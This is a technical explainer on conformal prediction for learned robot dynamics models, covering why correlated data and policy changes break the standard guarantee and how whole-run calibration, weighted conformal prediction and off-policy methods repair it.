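# Conformal Prediction for Learned Dynamics Models When Data Are Correlated and Policies Change

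## Conformal prediction for a learned dynamics model and why its standard proof fails

Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the 1990s, puts an error bound around a model's predictions. The user chooses how often the bound may fail, say 10% of the time, and holds back some data from training. The model's errors on those data give a margin that future errors should exceed at most 10% of the time. The method needs no assumption about the model, which can be anything from a straight line to a large neural network. This generality appeals to engineers in robotics and control, who increasingly rely on learned dynamics models. These models are fitted to data and predict a system's next state from its current state and the action taken.

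The method's one assumption about the data is that the held-out data and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Data from a moving physical system normally break this assumption, because each state depends on the one before it and because a new controller takes the system to states the old one seldom reached. Researchers have worked on three repairs: reweighting the old data by how likely the new controller is to produce them, subtracting a penalty for the dependence that remains between distant time steps, and adjusting the margin after each new outcome according to whether it fell within the margin.

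### The running system and the recipe

Take a system that moves in discrete time steps:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ) + wₜ

Here xₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the action, f the true dynamics, which nobody knows, and wₜ random noise, independent from step to step. The state could be the position and speed of a small warehouse robot, and the action its motor command. A policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, closes the loop. Engineers fit a model f̂ to logged data, and the natural measure of its error is the distance between the state it predicted and the state that followed:

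Rₜ = ‖xₜ₊₁ − f̂(xₜ, aₜ)‖

Statisticians call such a number a score, and a large score means the prediction was far off. With 99 held-out transitions and a miscoverage level α of 0.1, split conformal prediction, the most common form of the method, turns scores into a bound as follows.

1. Fit f̂ on one part of the data and freeze it.
2. Take n = 99 transitions that played no part in the fitting. These are the calibration data. Compute the score of each.
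3. Sort the scores and let the radius q be the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 0.9 × 100, the 90th smallest.
4. For a new state and action, compute f̂(x, a) and report every point within distance q of it as the prediction set.

If the 90th smallest score is 4 cm, the bound is a ball of radius 4 cm around each prediction. Very small calibration sets give no useful bound. With eight scores and α = 0.1, the rule requires the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so the radius is infinite by convention. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for control engineers, gives the general minimum as (1 − α)/α scores, which is 9 for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01.

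The guarantee depends on freezing the model in step 1. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) warns that the calibration set must contain no residuals from the model's own training data, because a model's errors are smaller on its training data than on new data. Someone who fits two models, picks the one with the smaller error on the calibration set and then calibrates it on that same set also loses the guarantee. This subtler mistake appears in an exercise in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026).

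### The proof by ranks

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the proof in a few lines. Let R₁ to R₉₉ be the calibration scores and R₁₀₀ the score of the new transition. The true next state lies in the prediction set exactly when R₁₀₀ ≤ q, where q is the 90th smallest calibration score.

If R₁₀₀ ≤ q, at most 89 of the other scores are strictly smaller, so R₁₀₀ is among the 90 smallest of the 100. If R₁₀₀ > q, at least 90 scores are smaller, so it is not. Coverage therefore occurs exactly when R₁₀₀ is among the 90 smallest scores. This equivalence holds for any list of numbers.

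The last step of the proof is the only one that uses exchangeability. If the 100 scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α, and when ties have probability zero it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The argument does not depend on the quality of f̂, so a poor model still gets 90% coverage, though with a large radius. The argument also does not require independence. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck without replacement, where each card depends on the others. The argument does require symmetry, meaning that the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones.

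### Four things that "90% coverage" can mean

Claims in this literature often sound alike and differ in what the probability averages over.

The rank proof establishes marginal coverage, which averages over the draw of both the calibration data and the test point. Lindemann and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated robot that must reach two locations known only through noisy sensors. They set a target of 95% and repeated the whole procedure 500 times, drawing new calibration data each time. Coverage was 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points. Each figure is within about 1.5 percentage points of the target, roughly the noise to expect from 500 repetitions.

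An engineer, however, calibrates once. Calibration-conditional coverage, which some papers call training-conditional, is the coverage for the calibration set actually drawn, claimed with a stated confidence. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for independent, continuously distributed scores this coverage follows a Beta distribution. With 99 scores and α = 0.1 it is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so about 6% of calibration sets of that size yield a true coverage below 85%. A more conservative choice, the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, gives at least 90% coverage with about 97% confidence. Lindemann and colleagues also present a cruder correction from Hoeffding's inequality, which would return an infinite radius at 95% confidence with so few scores. These results need independent data; exchangeability alone is not enough.

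Adaptive conformal inference, the online repair to conformal prediction, guarantees long-run coverage, which is the fraction of time steps in one realised sequence at which the true outcome fell in the prediction set. A robot that runs for 1,000 steps with 100 misses has a long-run coverage of 90%, even if all 100 misses came in a row while it crossed a wet patch of floor. A rule that outputs the set of all possible outcomes on nine steps out of ten and the empty set on the tenth also has 90% coverage, but it is useless.

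Trajectory-wise coverage is the probability that every step of a run is covered. It is far harder to achieve than coverage at each step. If each of 20 steps had a 90% chance of coverage and the misses were independent, the chance of covering all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

A safety certificate is a proved statement that a system, starting from a state drawn from a given distribution and acting under a given policy, stays in the safe set throughout a run of K steps with probability at least 1 − ζ. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) writes this requirement as a constraint on the policy being trained. Trajectory-wise coverage is directly useful for proving such a statement. If all the balls around the predicted states stay clear of the unsafe region, then any run in which every ball contains the true state is safe. Long-run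 coverage is not enough, because a system can spend 90% of its steps inside the bounds and crash during the rest. Marginal coverage of single steps is enough only with a further argument.

### Neighbouring errors resemble each other

Put the running system back into the proof. The prediction error at step t has two parts:

xₜ₊₁ − f̂(xₜ, aₜ) = [f(xₜ, aₜ) − f̂(xₜ, aₜ)] + wₜ

The bracketed term is the model's error. If the model were perfect, this term would be zero and the scores would be the sizes of the noise terms, which are independent. The standard proof would then hold even though the states are correlated. But a learned model's error depends on the system's state, which usually changes little in one step, so errors at successive steps tend to be similar.

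For example, let the true one-dimensional dynamics be xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + wₜ with noise of variance 1, and let the fitted model have a coefficient of 0.8. The error is then 0.1xₜ + wₜ, and the next error contains 0.1xₜ₊₁, which depends on both xₜ and wₜ. Once the system has settled, consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.14. This modest misfit produces only modest dependence, but the scores are no longer exchangeable and their possible ranks are no longer equally likely.

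Stronger dependence can reduce coverage far below the target. Suppose the warehouse robot alternates between equally long stretches on smooth floor, where the model's error is less than 1 cm, and rough floor, where it is more than 5 cm. An engineer calibrates on 99 consecutive steps, all from one stretch, and uses the radius much later. Half the time, the robot is then on the same kind of floor as during calibration, and coverage is 90%. A quarter of the time, calibration was on rough floor and the robot is now on smooth floor, so coverage is 100%. In the remaining quarter, the floors are reversed and coverage is 0%. Average coverage is therefore 70% instead of 90%, even though the robot, the floors and the policy have not changed. If the stretches lasted only two or three steps, the 99 scores would include many from each floor, and the shortfall would mostly disappear.

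Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*. They conclude that standard split conformal prediction stays approximately valid for stationary processes with weak dependence, and that one can bound the shortfall by a term that shrinks as dependence on the past decays, a property called mixing. They consider a change in the distribution itself the greater danger. But stationarity is already a strong assumption in control. Lee and Matni (2024), in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction*, point out that even a stable linear system with independent Gaussian noise is not strictly stationary unless it starts from its long-run distribution.

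Some recent work pools single transitions anyway. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) describes a controller that plans inside a latent world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short vector and predicts how that vector evolves. Its calibration sets for three simulated tasks hold between 80,000 and 200,000 transitions from expert runs, half used to fit the shape of the error region and half for the conformal step. The paper's justification is that these transitions resemble those met during planning, and that this preserves exchangeability. But similar distributions are not enough. In the example of the robot on two floors, the scores at calibration and at deployment had the same distribution, and coverage still fell to 70%. The models were also trained on these expert runs, so if the description is read literally, the warning about training residuals applies. The bounds may still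 hold in practice, since the dependence may well average out over so many transitions, but the proof does not cover this case.

### A new policy goes where the errors are larger

Marginal coverage is an average over states, weighted by how often each kind appears in the calibration data. These weights depend on the behaviour policy, which collected the data. Suppose it drives the robot slowly, so that 94 of the 99 calibration transitions are slow, with errors below 1 cm, and the other five are fast, with errors above 2 cm. The 90th smallest score belongs to a slow transition, so the radius is under 1 cm and the bound fails on every fast transition. Under the behaviour policy, these failures lower coverage by about five percentage points, and overall coverage is still the promised 90%.

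If we now deploy a target policy that drives fast half the time, coverage drops below 50% because every fast step is a miss. The dynamics f and the model f̂ have not changed, so the errors at any given state and action are the same as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outputs given the input stays the same. The standard proof fails because the new score comes from a different distribution than the old ones and tends to rank near the top.

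Tibshirani and colleagues measured the effect on real data from outside the field of control. They used 1,503 wind-tunnel measurements of aerofoil noise, fitted a linear model on a quarter of them and calibrated on another quarter. The 90% intervals covered 90.2% of ordinary test points on average over 5,000 random splits. Coverage fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test points to make certain values of two inputs more common. They chose a moderate shift, but a change of policy can cause a larger one. New policies are often designed to operate near the edge of the data, because systems tend to be faster and more efficient there.

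Using the bound can also cause the shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a vehicle that moves among other agents. Engineers calibrate a motion predictor while a nominal controller drives, then use the resulting radius to make the controller keep a larger distance. This changes the policy, so the other agents react differently, and the calibration data no longer match the conditions in which the radius is used.

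### Whole runs as data points

The usual way round both problems is to stop treating time steps as data points. Reset the system, draw a starting state from a fixed distribution, run one fixed policy for T steps, and repeat until there are N independent runs. Each run then contributes a single score, for example its largest error:

R⁽ⁱ⁾ = max over t ≤ T of ‖xₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ − x̂ₜ⁽ⁱ⁾‖ / σₜ

where x̂ₜ is the predicted state and σₜ a scale for step t. The runs are independent and identically distributed, hence exchangeable, and so are their scores. The rank proof applies word for word, with runs in place of transitions. Errors within a run may be as correlated as they like. If q is the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest of the N scores, a new run has all its errors within qσₜ with probability at least 1 − α. That is trajectory-wise coverage, the kind that a certificate needs.

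An earlier paper, *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), calibrates each time step separately across independent runs, at level α/T. The chance of a miss at any step is then at most α, whatever the dependence between steps. For a 50-step run and α = 0.1, each step needs a miscoverage level of 0.002, so the radius is finite only with at least 499 runs. With 1,000 runs, the radius at each step is the second-largest error. The maximum-error score needs only nine runs for a finite radius, and with 1,000 runs it uses the 901st smallest score, which is much further from the extremes. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) takes the maximum over every pair of prediction time and target time, so one radius covers all the forecasts a controller will make as it replans during the run.

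Prediction errors usually grow with the horizon, so without the scales σₜ the last step would dominate the maximum and early predictions would have needlessly wide margins. The scales must come from separate runs for the same reason the model must. Ma and colleagues collected 1,000 calibration runs for each task, using 100 to tune the step weights and the rest to compute the radius. In most of their environments, this method and the step-by-step sum gave nearly the same verified safety, but the sum did better on a two-dimensional drone. They attribute these results to their training method, which produces models whose error bounds vary little over time. The advantage of the maximum score therefore seems to depend a good deal on the system.

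Calibration on whole runs is still current practice. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates a latent world model this way because step-level bounds would need exchangeable steps, and then derives single-step thresholds from the run-level result. Its score measures how far the predicted latent state is from the one the network infers after receiving the next image. The bound therefore applies to latent states, and whether it transfers to physical positions depends on how well those states represent the world.

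### What the resets cost

With one score per run, a thousand runs of 50 steps contain 50,000 transitions but yield only 1,000 scores. This hardly matters in simulation, but on hardware a person or machine must return the system to a starting state drawn from the same distribution before each run. Lee and Matni object that the approach leaves out the case where a robot must act safely using data from a single run, and that runs with uneven lengths or unsystematic starting points cannot easily be reduced to independent data. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), which bounds a state estimator's error in this way, adds that the calibration runs must record the true state, so the method suits only systems for which such recordings exist offline.

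The guarantee also covers only a fixed horizon, so a bound for 50 steps does not apply at step 51. Ma and colleagues can choose the horizon after training their model, but the calibration runs must be at least that long. Chaining several 50-step guarantees requires adding their failure probabilities, and the system must begin each segment from the starting distribution used in calibration, which a robot in the middle of a task generally does not. The guarantee is also an average over runs. As *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* notes, it holds uniformly over the time steps of a run but not conditionally on a particular state, so coverage from a rare and difficult starting point can be much lower than the stated level.

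The most awkward restriction is that the policy must stay fixed. The calibration runs and the deployed run must come from the same closed loop, and improving the controller changes that loop. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) tries to preserve the guarantee across an update by bounding how far the update can shift the distribution. A simpler remedy is to collect new runs after every change. Ma and colleagues resample data with the latest policy in each training epoch and compute their final bounds for the finished policy, which is practical because their drones and carts are simulated. If the controller uses the new radius to decide how cautious to be, however, recalibrating changes the controller again, and the new runs no longer match it.

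## Proofs for a known change of policy: weighted conformal prediction

Collecting new runs after every change of policy takes time, and the new policy has to be run before there is any bound on the model's errors under it. Weighted conformal prediction reuses the old scores instead. It weights each score in proportion to the likelihood ratio of its data point, which is the point's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Tibshirani and colleagues proved that coverage of at least 1 − α then holds under the new distribution, as long as the user knows the ratio exactly. This condition is hard to meet for a dynamical system, and how hard depends on whether the data points are single transitions or whole runs.

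### How the weights enter the calculation

In the warehouse robot example, the behaviour policy drove fast about 5% of the time and the target policy drives fast half the time. If the target policy changes nothing else, a fast transition is 0.5/0.05 = 10 times as probable under it as under the behaviour policy, and a slow one is 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 times as probable. These ratios are the weights w.

Write Xᵢ for the input of calibration transition i, meaning its state and action, and x for the input of the new transition. The method divides every weight by the total:

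pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)]

The score of calibration transition i receives probability pᵢ, and the new transition receives probability w(x) divided by the same total. Because the new transition's score is unknown, the method places its probability at infinity, as if the error could be arbitrarily large. The radius q(x) is the smallest value at which the cumulative probability reaches 1 − α.

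With 94 slow and 5 fast calibration transitions and a slow new one, the weights add up to 100. The slow scores have a total probability of 49.5%, each fast score has 10%, and the remaining 0.5% is placed at infinity. The slow scores and the four smallest fast ones add up to only 89.5%, short of the required 90%, so the radius is the largest of the five fast errors. The radius is the same for a fast new transition. The weighted radius is therefore more than 2 cm, compared with less than 1 cm from the ordinary method.

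If all weights are equal, every share is 1/(n + 1) and the rule gives the same score as the ordinary recipe. Otherwise the radius can differ between new inputs, because the total includes w(x).

### Why the weighted bound is valid

Suppose somebody shuffles the 99 calibration transitions and the new one into a single pile and removes the labels. The proof works out how likely each of the 100 is to be the new one. Under exchangeability the answer is 1/100 for each, which gives another route to the standard guarantee. Now let the transitions be independent, with density p under the behaviour policy and p̃ under the target policy. The probability that transition zᵢ is the new one is proportional to

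p̃(zᵢ) × ∏ p(zⱼ) over all j ≠ i  =  [p̃(zᵢ)/p(zᵢ)] × ∏ p(zⱼ) over all j

The product on the right is the same for every i, so it cancels when we scale the 100 probabilities to sum to one. Each probability is then the transition's likelihood ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. Under covariate shift, the ratio depends only on the input, so this probability equals the share pᵢ.

Given the pile, the new score is a random draw from the weighted list of 100 scores, so it is at most the (1 − α) quantile of that list with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for every possible pile, so it also holds on average over piles.

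The list contains the new score, which we have not observed, so we replace it with infinity. If the new score is above the quantile, raising it further does not change the quantile. The new score therefore exceeds the quantile of the original list exactly when it exceeds the quantile of the modified list.

Tibshirani and colleagues state the theorem for a wider class of data, which they call weighted exchangeable. The joint density of such data factorises as

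f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁)

where g does not depend on the order of its arguments. Setting every w to 1 gives ordinary exchangeability. Independent draws from different distributions also fit, with likelihood ratios as the weights. The definition even admits dependent data, provided that all the dependence sits in g and so ignores order. A time series does not normally qualify, because its dependence follows the order of the steps.

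The covariate-shift version requires that the target policy produce only inputs that the behaviour policy could also have produced, because otherwise the likelihood ratio does not exist. It also requires the target distribution to be fixed independently of the calibration data, which rules out a controller that uses the bound to choose its actions. The user needs the weights only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels when the weights are normalised.

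The theorem gives no general upper limit on coverage like the ordinary 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), because the accumulated probability can jump by as much as the largest single share when it crosses 1 − α. In the robot example it jumps from 89.5% to 99.5%, so the bound is considerably more cautious than the user asked for.

The same weights also work without a separate calibration set. *JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) refits the model once without each data point and uses the errors on the omitted points. With the true weights, the proven coverage under covariate shift is 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α, as is usual for this leave-one-out scheme. The paper also shows how to estimate the probability that the error stays within a tolerance the user sets, such as the 3 cm of clearance that a robot has in an aisle. A safety engineer may find setting a tolerance more natural than choosing a coverage level.

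### When the prediction set is the whole space

If the new transition has more than a fraction α of the total weight, the calibration scores have less than 1 − α, and the radius is infinite. A finite radius therefore requires the calibration weights to add up to at least (1 − α)/α times the test weight, or nine times for α = 0.1. For example, with 99 calibration weights of 1, the largest test weight that gives a finite radius is 11. A test weight of 12 would be 12/111 = 0.108 of the total, so the radius would be infinite.

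If the target policy instead drives the robot fast all the time, slow transitions get weight 0 and fast ones get weight 20, so the share at infinity is 20/120, or about 17%. This exceeds 10%, so the 90% prediction set is unbounded. It is still valid, but useless. Only the five fast calibration scores have nonzero weight, and five scores are also too few for a finite 90% bound in the unweighted recipe. An engineer can detect this problem before computing any scores, because the share at infinity depends only on the weights.

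Between these extremes, a common heuristic measures how much information survives the weighting. The effective sample size is

n̂ = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

which equals n when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. For the robot that will drive fast half the time, the 99 calibration transitions are worth about 19. The guarantee of 1 − α holds regardless, since it averages over calibration sets. What suffers is the coverage for the calibration set actually drawn. Its standard deviation, about 3 percentage points with 99 equally weighted scores, would be about 6.5 with 19. Tibshirani and colleagues found that the formula explained the extra spread in their aerofoil experiment almost completely.

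### Weighting single transitions

When the data points are single transitions, a change of policy is a covariate shift, as the theorem requires, provided the recorded state includes everything that affects the next state. Suppose a low battery weakens the robot's acceleration, the log omits the battery level, and the faster policy drains the battery sooner. The same recorded state and action then lead to different next states under the two policies, and weighting the recorded inputs cannot correct this.

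The weight of a transition is

w(x, a) = [d_π(x) × π(a|x)] / [d_b(x) × π_b(a|x)]

Here π is the target policy, π_b is the behaviour policy, and d_π and d_b are the distributions of the states that each policy visits. The engineer usually knows both policies but not d_π, which depends on the true dynamics f through all the earlier steps, and f is what the model f̂ is meant to approximate. Simulating the target policy with f̂ gives an estimate of d_π, but the simulation is least reliable in states that the behaviour policy seldom visited, where the weights matter most.

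Tibshirani and colleagues describe a general way to estimate an unknown ratio. They train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from target inputs, and give each input the weight p̂/(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the classifier's probability that the input is from the target distribution. The classifier needs inputs from the target distribution but no outputs. This is useful in medicine, for example, where the input may be a patient's record and the output may take years to observe. It helps very little in a dynamical system, because each next state is the output of one step and part of the input to the following step. Anyone who has recorded the states and actions that the target policy produces can therefore compute the model's errors on them and calibrate on those errors directly.

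The theorem also requires independent calibration transitions, so it is safest to take one from each run. A thousand runs then give a thousand scores, as many as when each whole run is one data point. The guarantee is also weaker, since it covers one step of the new policy instead of a whole run.

### Weighting whole runs

Treating a run as the data point removes the unknown physics from the ratio. Write T(xₜ₊₁|xₜ, aₜ) for the probability density of the next state. The density of a run under the target policy is then

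p(x₁) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ|xₜ) × T(xₜ₊₁|xₜ, aₜ)

The density under the behaviour policy is the same with π_b in place of π. In the ratio, the starting distribution p and all the transition terms T cancel, which leaves

w(run) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|xₜ) / π_b(aₜ|xₜ)

This product contains only the action probabilities of the two policies. If the software that collected the data logged the probability of each action it chose, the weights are known exactly, however complicated the dynamics are. If the runs are independent and start from a common distribution, and each run's score is its largest error, weighted conformal prediction gives trajectory-wise coverage for a policy that nobody has yet deployed.

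The weight of the new run depends on its actions, so the radius of the bound is known only when the run ends. A controller that needs the radius in advance must use the maximum weight any run could have. This keeps the guarantee, because the quantile never decreases as the test weight grows, but the maximum can be enormous.

### The cost of a long horizon

Suppose that the robot chooses between two actions at every step. The behaviour policy picks each with probability 50%, and the target policy picks them with probabilities 90% and 10%, whatever the state. The ratio at each step is 1.8 if the robot takes the favoured action and 0.2 if it takes the other one. Its average under the behaviour policy is 1, as it is for every likelihood ratio. Its mean square is

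0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64

A run's weight is the product of the ratios at its steps, so the mean square of the weight over K steps is 1.64^K. When the number of runs n is large, the effective sample size is roughly n divided by this mean square. Over 20 steps the mean square is about 19,800, so about 20,000 runs under the behaviour policy are worth about as much as one run under the target policy.

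| Steps in a run | Mean square of the weight | Largest possible weight | Runs needed for a finite radius in advance (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.8 | about 16 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 19 | about 170 |
| 10 | 141 | 357 | about 3,200 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 127,000 | about 1.1 million |

The last column follows from the requirement that the calibration weights, which average 1, add up to nine times the largest possible test weight. Nine fresh runs of the target policy would also give a finite radius. If the robot can be reset, collecting those runs is better than reweighting 20-step runs under this shift.

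The loss is much smaller when the policies are similar. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) derives the largest weight for policies that usually follow a common rule and sometimes act at random. Suppose there are ten possible actions, and the behaviour policy acts at random 40% of the time and the target policy 15% of the time. By the paper's formula, the weight is then at most 1.35 per step, but this still compounds to up to about 170,000 over 40 steps.

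The mean square of the ratio grows only at steps where the two policies choose with different probabilities, because the ratio is exactly 1 at all the others. If the robot's new policy differed from the old one only at three junctions in a 20-step run, with the same 50/50 and 90/10 probabilities there, the mean square would be 1.64³ ≈ 4.4, and 1,000 old runs would be about as useful as 227 new ones. Weighting therefore suits small, local revisions of a policy far better than a wholesale replacement.

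### Policies that do not randomise

Many engineering controllers are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in a given state. If the behaviour policy is deterministic, every other action has probability zero, and the ratio has a zero denominator whenever the target policy picks a different action. Foffano and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, as do Tibshirani and colleagues in their theorem. Collecting more data with the same behaviour policy would not help, because that policy never takes the new action in that state.

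If the behaviour policy is random and the target policy is deterministic, whether the weights are defined depends on the kind of action. When the behaviour policy chooses randomly among finitely many actions, each run has a well-defined weight, which is zero if the run departs from the target policy at any step. With two equally likely actions at each step, about one 20-step run in a million follows the target policy throughout. When the actions are continuous, such as a motor voltage, the probability of randomly choosing the target's exact value is zero, so the weights are undefined.

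Engineers can add random noise to both policies so that the likelihood ratio between them exists. Suppose both policies draw a one-dimensional action from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and their mean actions differ by δ. The mean square of the ratio is then exp(δ²/s²) per step. Over 20 steps, it is e⁵, or about 150, if the means differ by s/2 at every step, and e²⁰, or almost 500 million, if they differ by s. More noise makes the weights less variable, but it also makes both policies worse at driving, and the bound applies to the noisy target policy, not the noise-free one the engineers wanted.

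### Predicting the outcome of an untried policy

Off-policy evaluation is a closely related problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from rewards. The goal is to predict the return, meaning the total reward over a run, that a new policy would earn, using only data from an old one. Foffano and colleagues apply weighted conformal prediction to this problem, with the initial state as the input and the return as the output.

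They do not weight each run by its own product of ratios. Their weight belongs to the pair of initial state x and return y, and it is the average of that product over all the runs of the behaviour policy that started in x and earned y:

w(x, y) = E[ ∏ₜ π(aₜ|xₜ)/π_b(aₜ|xₜ) | initial state x, return y ]

This is the likelihood ratio of the pair (x, y) under the two policies, and the theorem requires nothing more when the score depends only on x and y. Averaging never increases the mean square of the weights and sometimes reduces it drastically. If the return hardly depends on the actions, the averaged weight is close to 1 even when the individual products vary by factors of thousands. The argument doesn't rely on any property specific to rewards, so the largest prediction error of a run could replace the return.

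A symmetric score centres the interval on the return expected from the old policy, so the interval has to widen in both directions when the new policy earns more or less than that. Foffano and colleagues instead compute separate quantiles for the lower and upper ends, each at level α/2. The interval can then move towards the new policy's returns, with the same coverage guarantee.

The averaged weight has to be learned from data, however, and long horizons make this difficult. Foffano and colleagues average the products over training runs, or train a neural network to predict them. They report that for long horizons and dissimilar policies, most of the products are close to zero and a few are extremely large, so a network tends to learn to output zero. Their bound on the number of runs needed for an accurate average grows with the square of the largest possible weight. For the 40-step example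 above, with a largest weight of 170,000, an accuracy of 0.1 would take more than a trillion runs for each pair of initial state and return. That is a worst-case bound, but even a small fraction of that number would be too many to collect.

They also prove what an error in the weights costs. If ŵ is the estimated weight and w the true one, coverage is at least

1 − α − Δ, where Δ = ½ E|ŵ(X, Y) − w(X, Y)|

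with the expectation taken under the behaviour policy. The proof is short. The estimated weights, scaled to average 1, are the exact weights for some other distribution, and the guarantee holds in full for that distribution. Half the expected weight error is the total variation distance between that distribution and the true target, which is the largest amount by which the two can disagree about the probability of any event. Coverage is the probability of an event, so it cannot differ by more than Δ. If the weights are off by 0.2 on average, a nominal 90% guarantee falls to 80%. The user cannot compute Δ, since it contains the true weights, so the result describes how the method degrades without telling anyone how far it has degraded in a given case.

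*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) selects runs instead of weighting each one by its product of policy ratios. At each logged step, it draws an action from an auxiliary policy proportional to π/π_b, the ratio of target to behaviour probabilities, and keeps the runs in which every draw matches the log. Suppose the behaviour policy turns left 80% of the time and the target policy 50%. The auxiliary policy then turns left 20% of the time, so matches on the left occur with probability 0.8 × 0.2 and matches on the right with probability 0.2 × 0.8. These are equal, as the target policy requires. Drawing from the target policy itself would generally give the wrong mixture. In this example it would match half of the left turns and half of the right turns, so 80% of the kept turns would still be to the left. Selection with the auxiliary policy still keeps runs from some initial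 states more often than others, and weighted conformal prediction corrects this one remaining difference.

This coverage guarantee is exact for any number of runs if the user knows the behaviour policy, but holds only in the limit of unlimited data if the user has to estimate it. The method also needs every action to have a probability bounded away from zero in every state, and it handles only finitely many actions, leaving continuous ones to future work. The number of surviving runs shrinks exponentially with the horizon. With a 50/50 behaviour policy and a 90/10 target, half the runs survive each step, so about one in a million survives 20 steps. To reduce this problem, Zhang and colleagues offer variants that use every run or repeat the selection many times, but they consider the problem unavoidable without further assumptions about the system. Their simulations go no further than five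 steps.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) makes such an assumption to handle runs that never end. It corrects for the change of policy over k steps and relies on a learned model of the return distribution for the rest. The coverage bound is asymptotic, with separate penalties for errors in the weights and errors in the return model. A larger k relies less on the model but makes the weights harder to estimate. This is a reasonable trade, though the guarantee was attractive because it did not depend on a learned model, and now it does.

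### What can be proved about learned weights

*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that without any prior knowledge of the shift, such as the ratio of the input densities, a prediction set with guaranteed coverage has infinite volume with high probability, which makes it uninformative. Intuitively, the set would have to keep its coverage even if the target distribution were concentrated on inputs that the calibration data almost never include.

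This result is a serious obstacle for single transitions, because the state distribution under the new policy is unknown. It matters much less for whole runs, because logged action probabilities supply the kind of prior knowledge that the impossibility result assumes is missing. With these probabilities, the finite-sample guarantee is available again, but it requires the extra runs already described.

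When the weights must be learned, the best available results are doubly robust, meaning that the method tolerates an error in one of two estimates if the other is good. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) shows where this comes from. Let m̂(x; q) be an estimate of the probability that the score at input x is at most q. The coverage of radius q under the target distribution is then

E[1{R ≤ q} − m̂(X; q)] + E[m̂(X; q)]

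where 1{R ≤ q} is 1 if the score is at most q and 0 otherwise. The two occurrences of m̂ cancel, so the identity holds however bad the estimate is. The method estimates the second term from target inputs and the first from calibration scores with the estimated weights. If the weights are right, the first term corrects any error in m̂. If m̂ is right, the difference inside the first term averages to zero at every input, so wrong weights do no damage.

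According to the summary in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025), the coverage error is then bounded by the product of the two estimation errors. Two errors of around 10% would lead to a coverage error on the order of 1%, up to constants. These coverage results are asymptotic, however. For a learned dynamics model, m̂ must also predict how wrong f̂ will be at each state and action, which is hardest to learn where the behaviour policy left few data. Both estimates are therefore likely to fail in the same places, and the bound is weak there because both errors are large. The method also still needs inputs from the target distribution, which for a dynamical system means states that the new policy has visited.

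### Any joint distribution, at a price

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, noticed that the argument about the shuffled pile never really needed weighted exchangeability. For any joint density f of the n + 1 data points, the probability that zᵢ came last, given the unordered pile, is

Σ f(orderings that end in zᵢ) / Σ f(all orderings)

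If we use these probabilities as the shares and again place the new point's share at infinity, coverage is at least 1 − α. Exchangeability and weighted exchangeability make the formula easy to compute, but the guarantee does not require either.

The sums are hard to compute because they run over all (n + 1)! orderings, which is 3.6 million for nine calibration points and roughly 10¹⁵⁸ for 99. The user must also know f, but people usually choose conformal prediction because they don't know it.

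Prinster and colleagues make the formula practical in a case they call multistep feedback covariate shift. An algorithm chooses each new experiment, such as the next protein to synthesise, using all earlier results, while the relation between experiment and outcome stays the same. That relation cancels from the formula, leaving only the probabilities with which the algorithm chose its experiments, which its designer knows. The number of terms falls to (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t) at step t, which is still 52 million for 32 initial points and five steps. Keeping only the factors from the two most recent steps reduces this to 1,332. The exact guarantee does not cover that approximation, although coverage held in their simulated experiments. Some of the intervals were infinite, which they attribute to the algorithm choosing experiments too far from its data. They show that limiting the algorithm's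 choices keeps the intervals finite.

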